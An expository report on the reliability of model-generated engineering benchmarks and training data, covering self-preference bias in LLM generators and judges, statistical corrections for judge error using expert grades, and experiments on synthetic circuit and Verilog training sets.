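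When a test has no answer key, writing style alone can favor the model that wrote it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara for all three to translate into English. When an independent program graded the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on its rivals'. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, the gain was 0.26 to 0.55 places, and each model ranked itself first.

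Xu and colleagues attribute this to repetitive writing. In languages a model knows poorly, it reuses a few patterns, which it then handles better than its rivals do. They describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean. That was true for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still favoured itself by about 0.2 of a place in both languages. A specialised branch of engineering might resemble a language the model knows poorly, though none of these studies tested that.

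The same experiment supports the point about the spread of ability. When the three leading models ranked three much weaker open models instead of one another, their rankings agreed.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, grading alone produced a larger bias than writing alone. When the three leading models graded English translations of human-written texts, each ranked itself 0.30 to 0.44 places higher than its rivals ranked it. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were modestly lenient, but not enough to change the models' ranking much. Writing bias and grading bias could both have helped GPT-5 in ERI.

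### Whether mixing generators removes it

One remedy is to have several companies' models write the test. Yuan, Li and colleagues first had the generators share lists of topics, reword one another's questions and compare answers, which lowered the bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the resulting tests reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to the generators that agreed most with the combined result reduced it to 0.014. The correlation with MATH rose from 0.79 to 0.94. In the other two subjects, the correlation rose to 0.83 and 0.81.

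Much of this is dilution. If a model has an advantage of 0.100 on its own questions and writes a third of the test, its overall advantage should be about 0.033. Yuan, Li and colleagues measured 0.031 with three equally weighted generators. With seven, dilution alone would give 0.014, and they measured 0.008.

Mixing did much less to improve the reference answers. Another model, o3-mini, judged 87.7% of them correct before these steps and 89.2% afterwards. So a mixed test can be fair to each of its generators even when more than a tenth of its answers are wrong. Mixing also can't remove the errors that models from different companies share.

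### Making generated problems harder

If models tend to write easy questions, benchmark builders can try to use a generation method that makes the problems harder. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) describes one such method, CHASE, which starts from a simple problem with a known answer, then hides parts of the solution.

In the mathematics version, a model takes a school word problem and writes a continuation that depends on the problem's answer without stating it. If Jack ends up with 4 pens, the continuation might be "Jill has three times as many pens as Jack. How many does Jill have?" Two other models solve each new step, and the program discards the step unless both get the stored answer. The process can repeat until the problem has eight steps.

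An electronics version might feed the output of the 1-volt divider into an amplifier that draws no current and has a gain of 5, then connect a 1,000-ohm resistor from the amplifier's output to ground. The model would have to report only the current in that resistor, which is 3.33 milliamperes. To get it, the model would first have to find the divider's output, 0.667 volts, and then the amplifier's output, 3.33 volts.

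CHASE also produces questions whose answers are scattered across long documents, and programming tasks in which the model must find the right functions among many irrelevant ones. Of 15 models from 2024, the best scored 65% in mathematics, 63% on documents and 38% in programming. Three leading models scored 83% to 89% on mathematics problems generated by more direct prompting. Patel and colleagues read 100 of those simpler problems and found errors in 34.

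CHASE is hard partly because Patel and colleagues discarded about 75% of the mathematics problems that GPT-4o mini could solve. The model scored 48% on the remaining problems, which implies that it could have solved about 79% before filtering. They filtered the simpler problems in the same proportion, so the chained structure itself does seem to add difficulty. But this kind of filter understates GPT-4o mini's ability relative to other models, which is the opposite of own-family favouritism.

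Filtering also increases the share of faulty problems in the test, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam. If GPT-4o mini failed every faulty problem here, their share became about two and a half times as large.

Patel and colleagues relied on models for most of the checking, so the share of flawed items is unknown. They expect some wrong answers and ambiguous questions, and they accept a small number of errors because of the method's other advantages. For a chained circuit problem, a builder could avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the netlist to a simulator, which would compute the final current however many intermediate steps the question leaves out.

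## How much expert work can be saved

A simulator can compute an answer, but someone still has to decide what a test should contain, and someone who knows the subject has to check many of the answers. Experts can do a small part of each job and leave the rest to a model. The savings depend on how well the experts' work guides or corrects the model's.

### A written schema and sixteen examples

In a framework from September 2026, Truong and colleagues tried to reduce expert authors' share of the work. The social workers in their study observe school classrooms and use a chatbot to prepare questions for teachers. In earlier workshops, 19 of them had written 16 example prompts. The framework adds a schema, which is a form with eight fields that experts check and correct. It describes who uses the chatbot, what skill the test should measure, which elements can vary (such as the people involved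 and the behaviour observed), and what every item must contain. A language model then writes items from the completed form.

An electronics company could fill in the same form. The users might be junior engineers with a faulty prototype, and the skill might be finding the fault. Six kinds of circuit, eight kinds of fault and four sets of measurements would give 192 combinations. An engineer could write those three lists in far less time than 192 problems.

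To test the schema, Truong and colleagues compared it with a simpler prompt that contained two sentences about the field and a few examples. Both methods used only three of the 16 examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 items with each. Six social workers read five items from each set, and five of the six preferred the schema's. They found nearly all the situations realistic, but the simpler prompt tended to produce isolated incidents, such as a teacher not helping a child open a snack bag. A realistic classroom event isn't necessarily one that people would ask a chatbot about. One social worker said she would look for a larger pattern before consulting a chatbot, and would never consult one about a situation that needed immediate action.

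The schema's items covered 23% of the possible combinations of elements, compared with 16% for the simpler prompt. Both figures are low, partly because the number of items limits coverage. In the electronics example, 100 items with one combination each could cover at most 52%.

The 16 examples mattered less than the form. The schema's items scored about as well on the automatic measures with no examples as with all 16. Including examples lowered coverage by about 3% on average, perhaps because the model stayed close to them. Adding a short description of the users raised measured realism by about 12%. An expert's time is probably better spent describing the users and listing what can vary than writing another example.

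Truong and colleagues nevertheless reject full automation and recommend using their measures to aid expert review. Their measure of writing style showed no advantage for the schema, although the social workers clearly preferred its style. The measures of realism also depend on the 16 examples being typical of what users write, but several people had polished those examples together.

The experts' pay implies that checking the schema and reviewing the items took nine hours in total and cost $540, excluding the workshops and the researchers' own time. The money paid only for prompts, not reference answers. An engineering benchmark built this way would save most of the hours spent writing questions, but engineers or a simulator would still have to supply and check the answers.

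### Correcting a judge with a hundred expert grades

Grading offers a larger saving because the cost returns with every new model. An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its errors go straight into the score. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of expert grades to measure those errors and remove their average effect. For answers marked right or wrong, it works like this:

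1. The judge grades every answer, and the builder averages its verdicts.
2. An engineer grades a random sample of the answers.
3. For each answer in the sample, the builder subtracts the judge's grade from the engineer's.
4. The builder adds the average of these differences to the judge's overall average.

As a formula, this is

```
estimate = J + (1/m) × Σ (expert − judge)
```

where J is the judge's average over all the answers, m is the number of expert grades, and the sum runs over the expert-graded subset. Suppose the judge passes 3,000 of 5,000 answers, or 60%. In a random sample of 100, it passes 61 and the engineer passes 52. The average difference is −9 points, so the estimate is 51%.

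The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it imprecise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance, which in simpler notation is

```
variance = p × (1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m
```

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge grades, p is the share the judge passes, d is the share on which the judge and the expert disagree, and b is the difference between p and the true accuracy. The standard error is the square root of the variance and gives the typical size of the random error in the estimate.

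If a model answers 50% of questions correctly, 100 expert grades alone give a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5 points. Now suppose 5,000 answers are also graded by a judge that is wrong 10% of the time, equally often in both directions. Then p is 0.5, d is 0.1 and b is 0, so the variance is 0.25/5,000 + 0.1/100 = 0.00105 and the standard error falls to 3.2 points. Reaching that precision without the judge would take 238 expert grades. At the $25 per grade assumed earlier, using the judge saves about $3,450 for each model tested.

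The method helps because the engineer's grades vary a lot from one answer to the next, while the differences between the engineer's grades and the judge's are mostly zero. That advantage disappears when disagreements are common. With a judge that is wrong 30% of the time, the standard error is 5.5 points, which is larger than the error from using the engineer's grades alone.

A tuned version avoids this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight that shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse. Chen and colleagues show that, for right-or-wrong grades and large samples, no method with equally few assumptions is more precise. The figures below are for the same 100 expert grades, 5,000 judged answers and 50% accuracy.

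| Judge's error rate | Standard error, plain version | Standard error, tuned version | Expert grades needed to match the tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 points | 2.3 points | 486 |
| 10% | 3.2 points | 3.1 points | 268 |
| 20% | 4.5 points | 4.0 points | 155 |
| 30% | 5.5 points | 4.6 points | 119 |

Beyond a certain point, adding more model-judged answers hardly reduces the uncertainty, because what remains comes from the expert sample. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found this on a product-search benchmark with 30 human-labelled queries. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 queries cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, but using only 3,000 queries cut it nearly as much.

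About 48 human labels would have given the same smaller error, so the full run spent $946 on the equivalent of 18 extra labels, or about $50 per label. At 3,000 queries, the cost would be under $3 per label.

Divekar also used the method to choose between three versions of a working search system, with 100 human labels that took two hours of expert time. A live trial confirmed the choice, and daily sales rose by about 4%. Engineering would take more expert time, since 100 answers at 15 minutes each take 25 hours.

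### Why the judge saves least on the best models

How much a judge can save depends on the correlation between its verdicts and the experts', r. Even with unlimited judged answers, each expert grade becomes worth at most

```
1 / (1 − r²)
```

grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased correction of this kind can do better. They then showed that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right. In that case the factor is at most two, and a builder still needs at least half the expert grades.

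The worked example exceeds that limit because the judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time, while the model is right only 50% of the time. If the model were also right 90% of the time, the factor would fall to 1.6 with the same judge. The plain version would then have a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 3.0 for the experts alone, and only the tuned version, at 2.4, would still be an improvement.

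High agreement with the experts is weak evidence that a judge is useful here. A judge that passed every answer would agree with them on 90% of this model's answers without identifying any of the wrong ones. A useful judge has to identify the model's few failures, and it can't do that reliably if it makes mistakes as often as the model does.

The proof assumes right-or-wrong scores, a randomly chosen expert sample, and a correction that is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that report a probability instead of a verdict, though only for prediction-powered inference. They also show that the limit loosens for better judges, so one that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could reduce expert work by up to a factor of four.

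The limit matters most for the newest models, because people most want to test a model when it has just come out, and the judges available then are often no better than the model. In experiments on MMLU with right-or-wrong verdicts, Dorner and colleagues found that savings above a factor of two were possible only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The factor was often well below two.

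Skipping the correction is worse, because a judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time can be biased by up to 10 points in either direction, and the bias can differ between models. Its raw scores are therefore guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores are more than 20 points apart. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, 79% of the answers were correct, but the ten best models were ranked badly out of order. Because the bias can differ between models, a benchmark builder needs a new expert-graded sample for each one.

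The limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, which is often true in engineering. The verifier in PCBSchemaGen is an example, but even a good verifier doesn't save much expert checking of the strongest models. If the error rates that a board designer found in this verifier's verdicts held for every model, using it could let each expert grade replace about six for a model whose designs it accepts 39% of the time, but only 1.8 for GPT-5.4, which had 94% accepted.

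### Methods that model the judge's error rates

Prediction-powered inference never asks what kind of mistakes the judge makes. An older approach, which epidemiologists use to correct imperfect medical tests, estimates two rates from the expert-graded subset: the share of right answers the judge passes (q1) and the share of wrong answers it fails (q0). The corrected accuracy is

```
(p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)
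```

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it passes 60% of a model's answers, the model's true accuracy is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 50%. Without this correction, the judge's pass rate overstates the accuracy of models below 75% and understates it for models above 75%, so models look more alike than they are.

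This approach allows the expert-graded subset to come from other models' answers, even if a different share of those answers is right. An engineer could in principle grade one set of answers and reuse the results for later models, whereas prediction-powered inference would be biased if used this way. But the reuse assumes that the judge catches a new model's mistakes as often as it caught the old models', which is doubtful if better models make subtler errors.

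Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this correction always gives a less precise estimate than prediction-powered inference when the judge is imperfect. In the worked example with 100 expert grades, the standard error would be about 3.9 points instead of 3.2.

Lee and colleagues also calculated when the correction beats using the experts alone. A judge that is equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers has to be correct more than 85% of the time. Even with a judge that is correct 90% of the time, the correction helps only if the model's accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

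Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. They restrict the error rates to ranges that the expert grades make plausible, which prevents wild estimates from small samples. On data about toxic comments and unsafe replies, this lowered the mean squared error (which combines bias and random error) by up to about 9%. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method, roughly the same improvement as adding 43 expert grades to 100. The gains were largest when there were few expert grades. However, the method has some bias, and more judged answers won't remove that bias if the allowed ranges exclude the judge's true error rates.

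A company may not need a score, only assurance that a model fails less often than some limit, such as 25% of design checks. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that makes the pass mark stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. In simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers, the test approved fewer of the models that met the limit than prediction-powered methods did, and fewer than it would have with the exact error rates. Feng and colleagues accept that loss because their test shows which kind of mistake the judge makes, which helps a company choose a better judge.

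All these methods improve on simply averaging the judge's verdicts, but none can make 100 expert grades as informative as thousands unless the judge is nearly perfect.

### How closely judges match professionals

The LLM judge's real error rate on engineering work matters a great deal, but hardly anyone has measured it. CIRCUIT's human graders checked a number-matching program, not an LLM judge, and nobody compared the ERI panel's grades with an engineer's.

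The best evidence comes from other professions. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 professionals wrote 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, each calling for a report of several pages. For each task, an expert wrote roughly 15 to 60 criteria, such as whether the report states a particular risk, then marked three models' reports against every criterion. This took 10 to 20 hours per task. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, the 80 tasks would cost $80,000 to $160,000.

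The experts' verdicts were consistent. When two more people with the same expertise redid 1,127 of them, agreement was 0.912 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges agreed with the experts much less. Wang and colleagues scored them by macro-F1, which averages performance on "yes" and "no" verdicts. Coin flips would score about 50, and perfect agreement would score 100. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.2 overall and 87.3 in physics, but only 70.2 in chemistry, where no other judge did better.

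If "yes" and "no" were equally common and the judge's errors were equally likely in both directions, a score of 79 would mean that the judge was wrong on about 21% of criteria. This is close to the 20% row of the table above, where 100 expert grades are worth about 155. Chemistry would be in the 30% row, where the judge adds almost nothing. These models date from 2025. Current judges may well do better, but the models they grade have also improved.

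Averages over many criteria seemed more accurate than single verdicts. The judge that Wang and colleagues chose for routine use, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, gave the three models overall scores that differed from the experts' by only 0.7 to 1.3 points, evidently because many of its errors cancelled out. But they chose it partly because it showed little bias between those same three models, so its scores for other models might be less accurate. Other judges were more biased. GPT-4.1 nano, for example, marked o3's reports down by 14.5 points and Grok 4's by less than one.

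Grading the three reports for half of the tasks cost 70 cents with GPT-OSS-120B and $41 with Gemini, so cost is no obstacle. The experts who check the judge are scarce, and they have to remain available. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions by company executives, warns that it relies on expert graders and that a different group would give somewhat different scores. Once the original experts leave, adding a new model means repeating the whole study. A builder who plans to correct a judge for several years should therefore budget for the same engineers to return, or have new engineers regrade some old answers to see whether standards have shifted.

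### Flaws that better grading leaves in place

A rough budget for ten models might include nine hours to check a schema and review sample items, which is how long the social workers needed, and 67 hours to audit 200 reference answers. Grading 100 answers from each model would take another 250 hours. At $100 an hour, the total is $32,600, about a fifth of the $170,000 assumed earlier for writing 200 items by hand and grading ten models once. With a judge that is wrong 10% of the time, the margin of error at 50% accuracy would be similar, about 6 points compared with 7 for the hand-written items.

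But the two tests are equally good only if the generated items are as good as the ones the engineers wrote. Correcting the grades can't establish that, because prediction-powered inference estimates the score experts would have given on the items in the test, however narrow those items are.

Correcting the judge's average with engineers' grades can't fix a badly posed question. Suppose an item asks for a power supply but doesn't say how much current the load draws. One engineer might fail a design that assumes a small load, and another might pass it. The correction moves the judge's average towards the engineers' grades, even though the question has no right answer. It also won't reveal a wrong reference answer if the engineers use that answer to grade replies.

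Engineers grading the subset can at least estimate how common such flaws are by noting whether each question is answerable and resembles real work. If 8 of 100 sampled questions fail either check, the share of flawed questions in the whole test is probably between 4% and 15%. Each sampled question should come from a different template.

A sample of existing items can't show which topics are missing. To find those, somebody has to compare the test with a list of what it should cover, such as the 192 combinations in the electronics example, and an engineer has to write that list.

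## Whether synthetic tasks are useful for training

A set of generated tasks that omits some topics and contains some wrong answers makes a poor test, but a model may still learn from it. Developers usually use such data for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. They can then measure the result on a separate test that other people wrote, so the data only has to improve the model. A benchmark has no such second check, so every wrong reference answer makes its scores less accurate.

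### Why some wrong examples do little harm

A model learns patterns that recur across many examples. Suppose a training set has 100 questions about the cutoff frequency of a low-pass filter, and only 40 of the answers are right. If the 60 wrong answers contain unrelated mistakes, the correct formula is still the only one that fits many of the examples. But if all 60 leave out the 2π, the wrong formula fits more examples than the correct one, and the model will probably learn it. This is a simplification, but it helps explain how Self-Instruct could improve GPT-3 when only 58% of the sampled outputs were correct.

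Correct solutions are still better for training than wrong ones. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems that a stronger model had written and solved. About 41,000 of the problems had two solutions, one that did well on the tests and one that failed nearly all of them. Averaged over six outside benchmarks, the model trained on the better solutions solved 3 percentage points more problems at the first attempt than the one trained on the worse solutions.

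The gap is small partly because every training set also included 70,000 good examples from public sources, so the bad solutions made up little more than a third of the code. The tests that sorted the solutions were also unreliable, and some of the "incorrect" solutions were probably right. Training on a set made up mostly of wrong answers could do much more harm.

Gureja and colleagues trained models on human-written and model-written solutions to the same problems, and the results differed by less than 1 point. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for general instructions, where a somewhat noisy model-written set trained models about as well as a carefully curated human-written set of the same size.

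Models can learn more from synthetic data than from the data used to generate it. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), small models learned much more from a stronger model's questions and answers than from the same number of original examples. On one arithmetic puzzle, however, they did slightly worse when the stronger model wrote the questions as well as the answers, because some of its questions were poor.

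### Training a small model to design analog circuits

The most complete engineering example is *SAFTAC*, a project at the University of Illinois that fine-tunes small open models. Its developers produced 8,626 design tasks of ten types from only 114 circuits:

1. They collected circuits from open databases and internal sources, and checked by hand that each netlist matched its schematic and had the right connections and labels.
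2. A language model described each circuit in words, and circuit experts reviewed the descriptions.
3. A script added the load that the circuit has to drive and filled in a testbench template for that type of circuit.
4. An optimiser tried many component sizes in a SPICE simulator. It looked for results in which no measure, such as gain or power, could improve without another getting worse. These results became the limits that a design must meet.

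The simulation ensures that every task has a solution. It also yields an average of about 76 tasks per circuit, each with different target numbers.

The developers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, in four stages. It first learned to describe netlists (2,949 examples), then to fill in a missing component (1,967), then to repair a failed design using simulation results (921). The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. This stage used 128 tasks from each of five circuit types. A design scored 1 if it met every limit, −1 if its wiring was faulty, and 0 otherwise. The model chose the components and connections, and the optimiser chose the component sizes.

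One of the repair examples has the kind of flaw that probably does little harm in training. An amplifier needs a bandwidth of 54.1 megahertz but reaches only 51.1, and its netlist contains an unnecessary capacitor at the output. The correction, written by a commercial model, sensibly removes the capacitor. But it also cites the reference netlist as confirmation of the diagnosis, and the model being trained has no reference netlist.

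The test had 64 new tasks from each of the five types, with eight attempts at each. Models could then revise a failed design once after seeing the simulation results. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Met every limit at first | After one revision | Failed designs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after SAFTAC training | 71.4% | 78.2% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5% | 70.4% | 33% |
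| GPT-5.4 | 51.8% | 66.9% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 53.3% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 27.4% | 28.7% | 2% |

After SAFTAC training, a small Qwen model that a company can run on its own computers beat two much stronger general models, Claude and GPT-5.4, on these tasks. Its lead halved once the models could revise, and Claude and GPT-5.4 repaired a larger share of their failures, though the failures that remained after SAFTAC training may have been harder to repair. The same training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 23.6% to 77.5% on the first attempt, so the gain isn't limited to Qwen.

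These results don't show how much the simulation contributed to the quality of the data. The developers removed training stages and changed the reward, but they didn't train a model on tasks that had skipped the simulation. In the closest experiment, they gave partial credit for each limit that a design met, and the first-attempt score was 61.8% instead of 71.4%. That experiment tested how to reward simulation results, but it didn't test whether using them to filter data helps.

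The test tasks may also have been quite similar to the training tasks. The two sets don't overlap, but the five types have only 59 reference circuits between them, and SAFTAC's developers don't describe keeping whole circuits out of training. Only six of the reference circuits are passive mixers, which shift a signal to another frequency. If the developers split the mixer tasks at random, nearly every test task would have had the same reference circuit as about twenty training tasks, with different target numbers. The trained model's largest first-attempt lead over Claude was also on passive mixers, 67.6% to 39.8%.

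Two other results suggest that the model did more than memorise. Across the five types, it produced 81 different successful circuits, so at least 22 were not copies of the 59 references, assuming that both counts treat equivalent circuits alike. It also improved on five types of circuit left out of training. With one revision allowed, its score rose from 1.6% to 41.4% on active mixers and from 18.4% to 58.6% on fully differential amplifiers, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points on the other three types. Active mixers have much in common with the passive mixers it was trained on.

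Those five types came from the same pipeline, with the same style of description and testbenches. The developers also tested the model inside AnalogCoder, an earlier system in which a model writes, simulates and corrects circuits. It scored 76.7% on current mirrors, which it had trained on, compared with 56.7% for GPT-5.4. On analog adders, which it had not trained on, it scored 73.3%, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.4.

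### Checked and unchecked hardware code

Digital circuits provide a more direct test of whether checking training data helps. Engineers describe these circuits in languages such as Verilog, and training sets usually pair a written specification with Verilog code. According to a comparison in *VeriLadder* (2026), the code in four such sets (RTLCoder, MG-Verilog, PyraNet and MetRex) was checked against the rules of the language but not against the specifications.

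Wei, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoder*, describe a faulty example from OriGen, a set of 217,462 model-written pairs of specifications and code. The specification asks for a circuit whose output is 1 only when all three inputs are 1. The code is valid Verilog, but it updates the output using the output's own value, which triggers another update, so the simulation never finishes.

To find such errors, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write a test for each design and ran the test in a simulator. If the design failed, the model could change the design, the test or both, with up to five attempts in total. This left 125,777 examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on equal numbers of validated and original examples. Their scores count a problem as solved if at least one of five attempts works.

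| Training data | VerilogEval | RTLLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 41.4% |
| Original OriGen examples | 53.5% | 44.8% |
| Validated examples | 55.8% | 48.3% |

Both tests come from other researchers, so the gains can't simply reflect the biases of the model that checked the data. But the evidence that validation helps is weak. The RTLLM scores differ by only one design at each step (12, 13 and 14 out of 29). On VerilogEval, validation added 2.3 points.

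The baseline is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Wei and colleagues report the untrained model's scores on the two halves of VerilogEval, which combine to 52.4%, not 46.8%. With that baseline, the original examples added only about 1 point and the validated ones about 3. The validated model's scores do match in both places, so the three rows may not all come from the same test settings.

GPT-4o mini also rewrote many of the failing designs during validation, so the benefit could come from removing errors, from the rewriting, or from both. The tests could also be very weak. The one for the three-input circuit sets all the inputs to 1 and checks that the output is 1, so a circuit that always outputs 1 would pass. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that passing their tests doesn't guarantee correctness.

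On a sample of 1,000 designs from each set, 53.5% of OriGen's original designs and 24.4% of RTLCoder's passed the generated tests. Faulty tests may have caused some of the failures, but a set with this many errors would still be useless as an answer key. Training on OriGen apparently improved the model somewhat anyway.

*Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses a similar filter, in which GPT-4o writes the testbench from both the instruction and the code. A model that has read faulty code may write a test that expects the fault. Writing tests from the specification alone avoids this risk.

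### When the tolerance ends

Checks on synthetic tasks can remove good examples if they are too strict, but weak checks miss systematic errors. Gureja and colleagues had software experts examine the tests a model wrote for 300 Python problems. The experts judged only 21% of the test sets correct and complete, and another 54% correct but missing cases. Of the solutions that failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts.

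Requiring solutions to pass two generated tests instead of one improved the trained model by 3 points, but requiring three or four made it worse. The stricter filters mostly removed hard problems, and in a separate experiment a training set with 40% hard problems beat one with 20% by 6 points. When the tests were thorough, accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of them usually worked better than requiring solutions to pass every test, but with simple tests a lower threshold slightly hurt performance.

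Other research on reasoning data has also found little benefit from filtering. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that no method of removing doubtful answers clearly beat training on all of them, though the unfiltered set was larger. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) found that removing examples by length and difficulty lowered performance, and attributed this to a loss of variety in the answers. Its filters did not test correctness directly, so the result suggests that narrowing the data can hurt training but does not justify keeping wrong circuits.

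Filtering can greatly shrink a hardware dataset. *OpenRTLSet* (2026) reports that Verilator, a program that converts Verilog into C++ for simulation, successfully processed only about 40% of MG-Verilog's 11,000 modules. If complicated modules fail more often, the remaining training data will consist mostly of simple circuits. Dataset builders should therefore compare the mix of circuit types and sizes before and after filtering.

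Variety also shrinks when models train repeatedly on their own output. Suppose one circuit in a hundred is of a rare type, and each new model trains on 100 circuits generated by the last one. Even if the model generates the rare type at the right rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 circuits is of that type. The next model then has no examples of it, and later models can't recover it from the generated data alone. The same loss can happen with real training sets, which are far larger but also contain far rarer cases.

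*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) reviews research on this problem. The damage is greatest when generated data progressively replaces real data, and adding real data in each round can reduce it. Methods with an external check, such as running the code, have been much more successful. A circuit simulator is such a check, but it can only reject bad designs and can't supply a type of circuit the model has stopped proposing. SAFTAC avoids much of the danger because it starts from existing circuits and goes through the process once.

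### When training and test items share a generator

A fine-tuned model can also appear to improve because it has learned the patterns in one generator's questions. The questions may always state the values in the same order, use certain circuits more often or require answers in a certain form. Held-out questions from the same generator share these patterns, so a model that learns them will score higher even if it is no better at engineering. If a model gains 15 points on the held-out questions but only 2 on a test written by engineers, most of the gain probably doesn't carry over to other engineering questions.

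This problem can arise with ERI's release. Naser and colleagues divide their model-written pairs into 45,415 for training, 2,671 for validation (checking progress during training) and 5,343 for testing. All three parts come from the same generator and the same grid of topics, task types and levels. Each combination has an average of about 39 training questions and between four and five test questions.

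Close paraphrases are likely to appear in both the training and test sets, because GPT-5 Mini received the same request ten times for each combination and the step that removes paraphrases is optional. A model trained on GPT-5 Mini's answers may also learn the mistakes in them and then be marked correct for repeating them on the test.

Naser and colleagues tested existing models and didn't report gains from training on ERI, so this is a risk for future users rather than a fault in their results. They warn that optimising for a benchmark can raise scores without making a model more robust, and they recommend also testing on unfamiliar questions. They plan to hold out whole subdomains in the next version. That would be a much better test of transfer, although the training and test questions would still share the generator's style and some of its mistakes.

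ScaleBench, a set of 200 Verilog design problems, is linked to training data in a different way, because its designs come from an existing dataset called RTLPP. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CorrectRTL*, selected the designs, then checked and improved the specifications by hand. The designs average 120 lines of code, compared with 16 in VerilogEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 20.5% of the ScaleBench problems at the first attempt, compared with about 80% of those in VerilogEval.

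The manual check reduces the risk of bad specifications, but the designs still aren't new. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) lists RTLPP among four training sets written by language models, and says such designs lack the complexity of real ones. A model trained on RTLPP may have seen the 200 designs, so anyone who uses ScaleBench to test a fine-tuned model needs to know what was in the model's training data.

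Wang and colleagues used ScaleBench to test a system that looks up examples while it writes code. The same question applies to this system, although it involves no training. Its library contains 9,246 blocks of code from sets such as MG-Verilog, OriGen and RTLCoder. Looking up examples raised Claude's score from 28% to 40%, and a further correction step raised it to 49%. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates within the library but don't report checking it for overlap with the 200 test designs.

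Their other results give no sign that overlap inflated the score. The full system eliminated 56% of Claude's initial failures on VerilogEval's human-written descriptions and 36% on ScaleBench. A large overlap might have made the ScaleBench percentage the higher of the two, although ScaleBench's designs are also harder to fix.

Wang and colleagues could settle the question by removing every library block that closely resembles part of a test design and running the system again. *From Mirage to Grounding* (2026) applies a simple version of this precaution to training data, removing any example whose ROUGE-L overlap with the test sets was above 0.5. ROUGE-L compares wording, so it can miss a copy of a circuit that uses different signal names. For circuits, comparing the components and connections would be safer, as would keeping every variant of a circuit on the same side of the train-test split.
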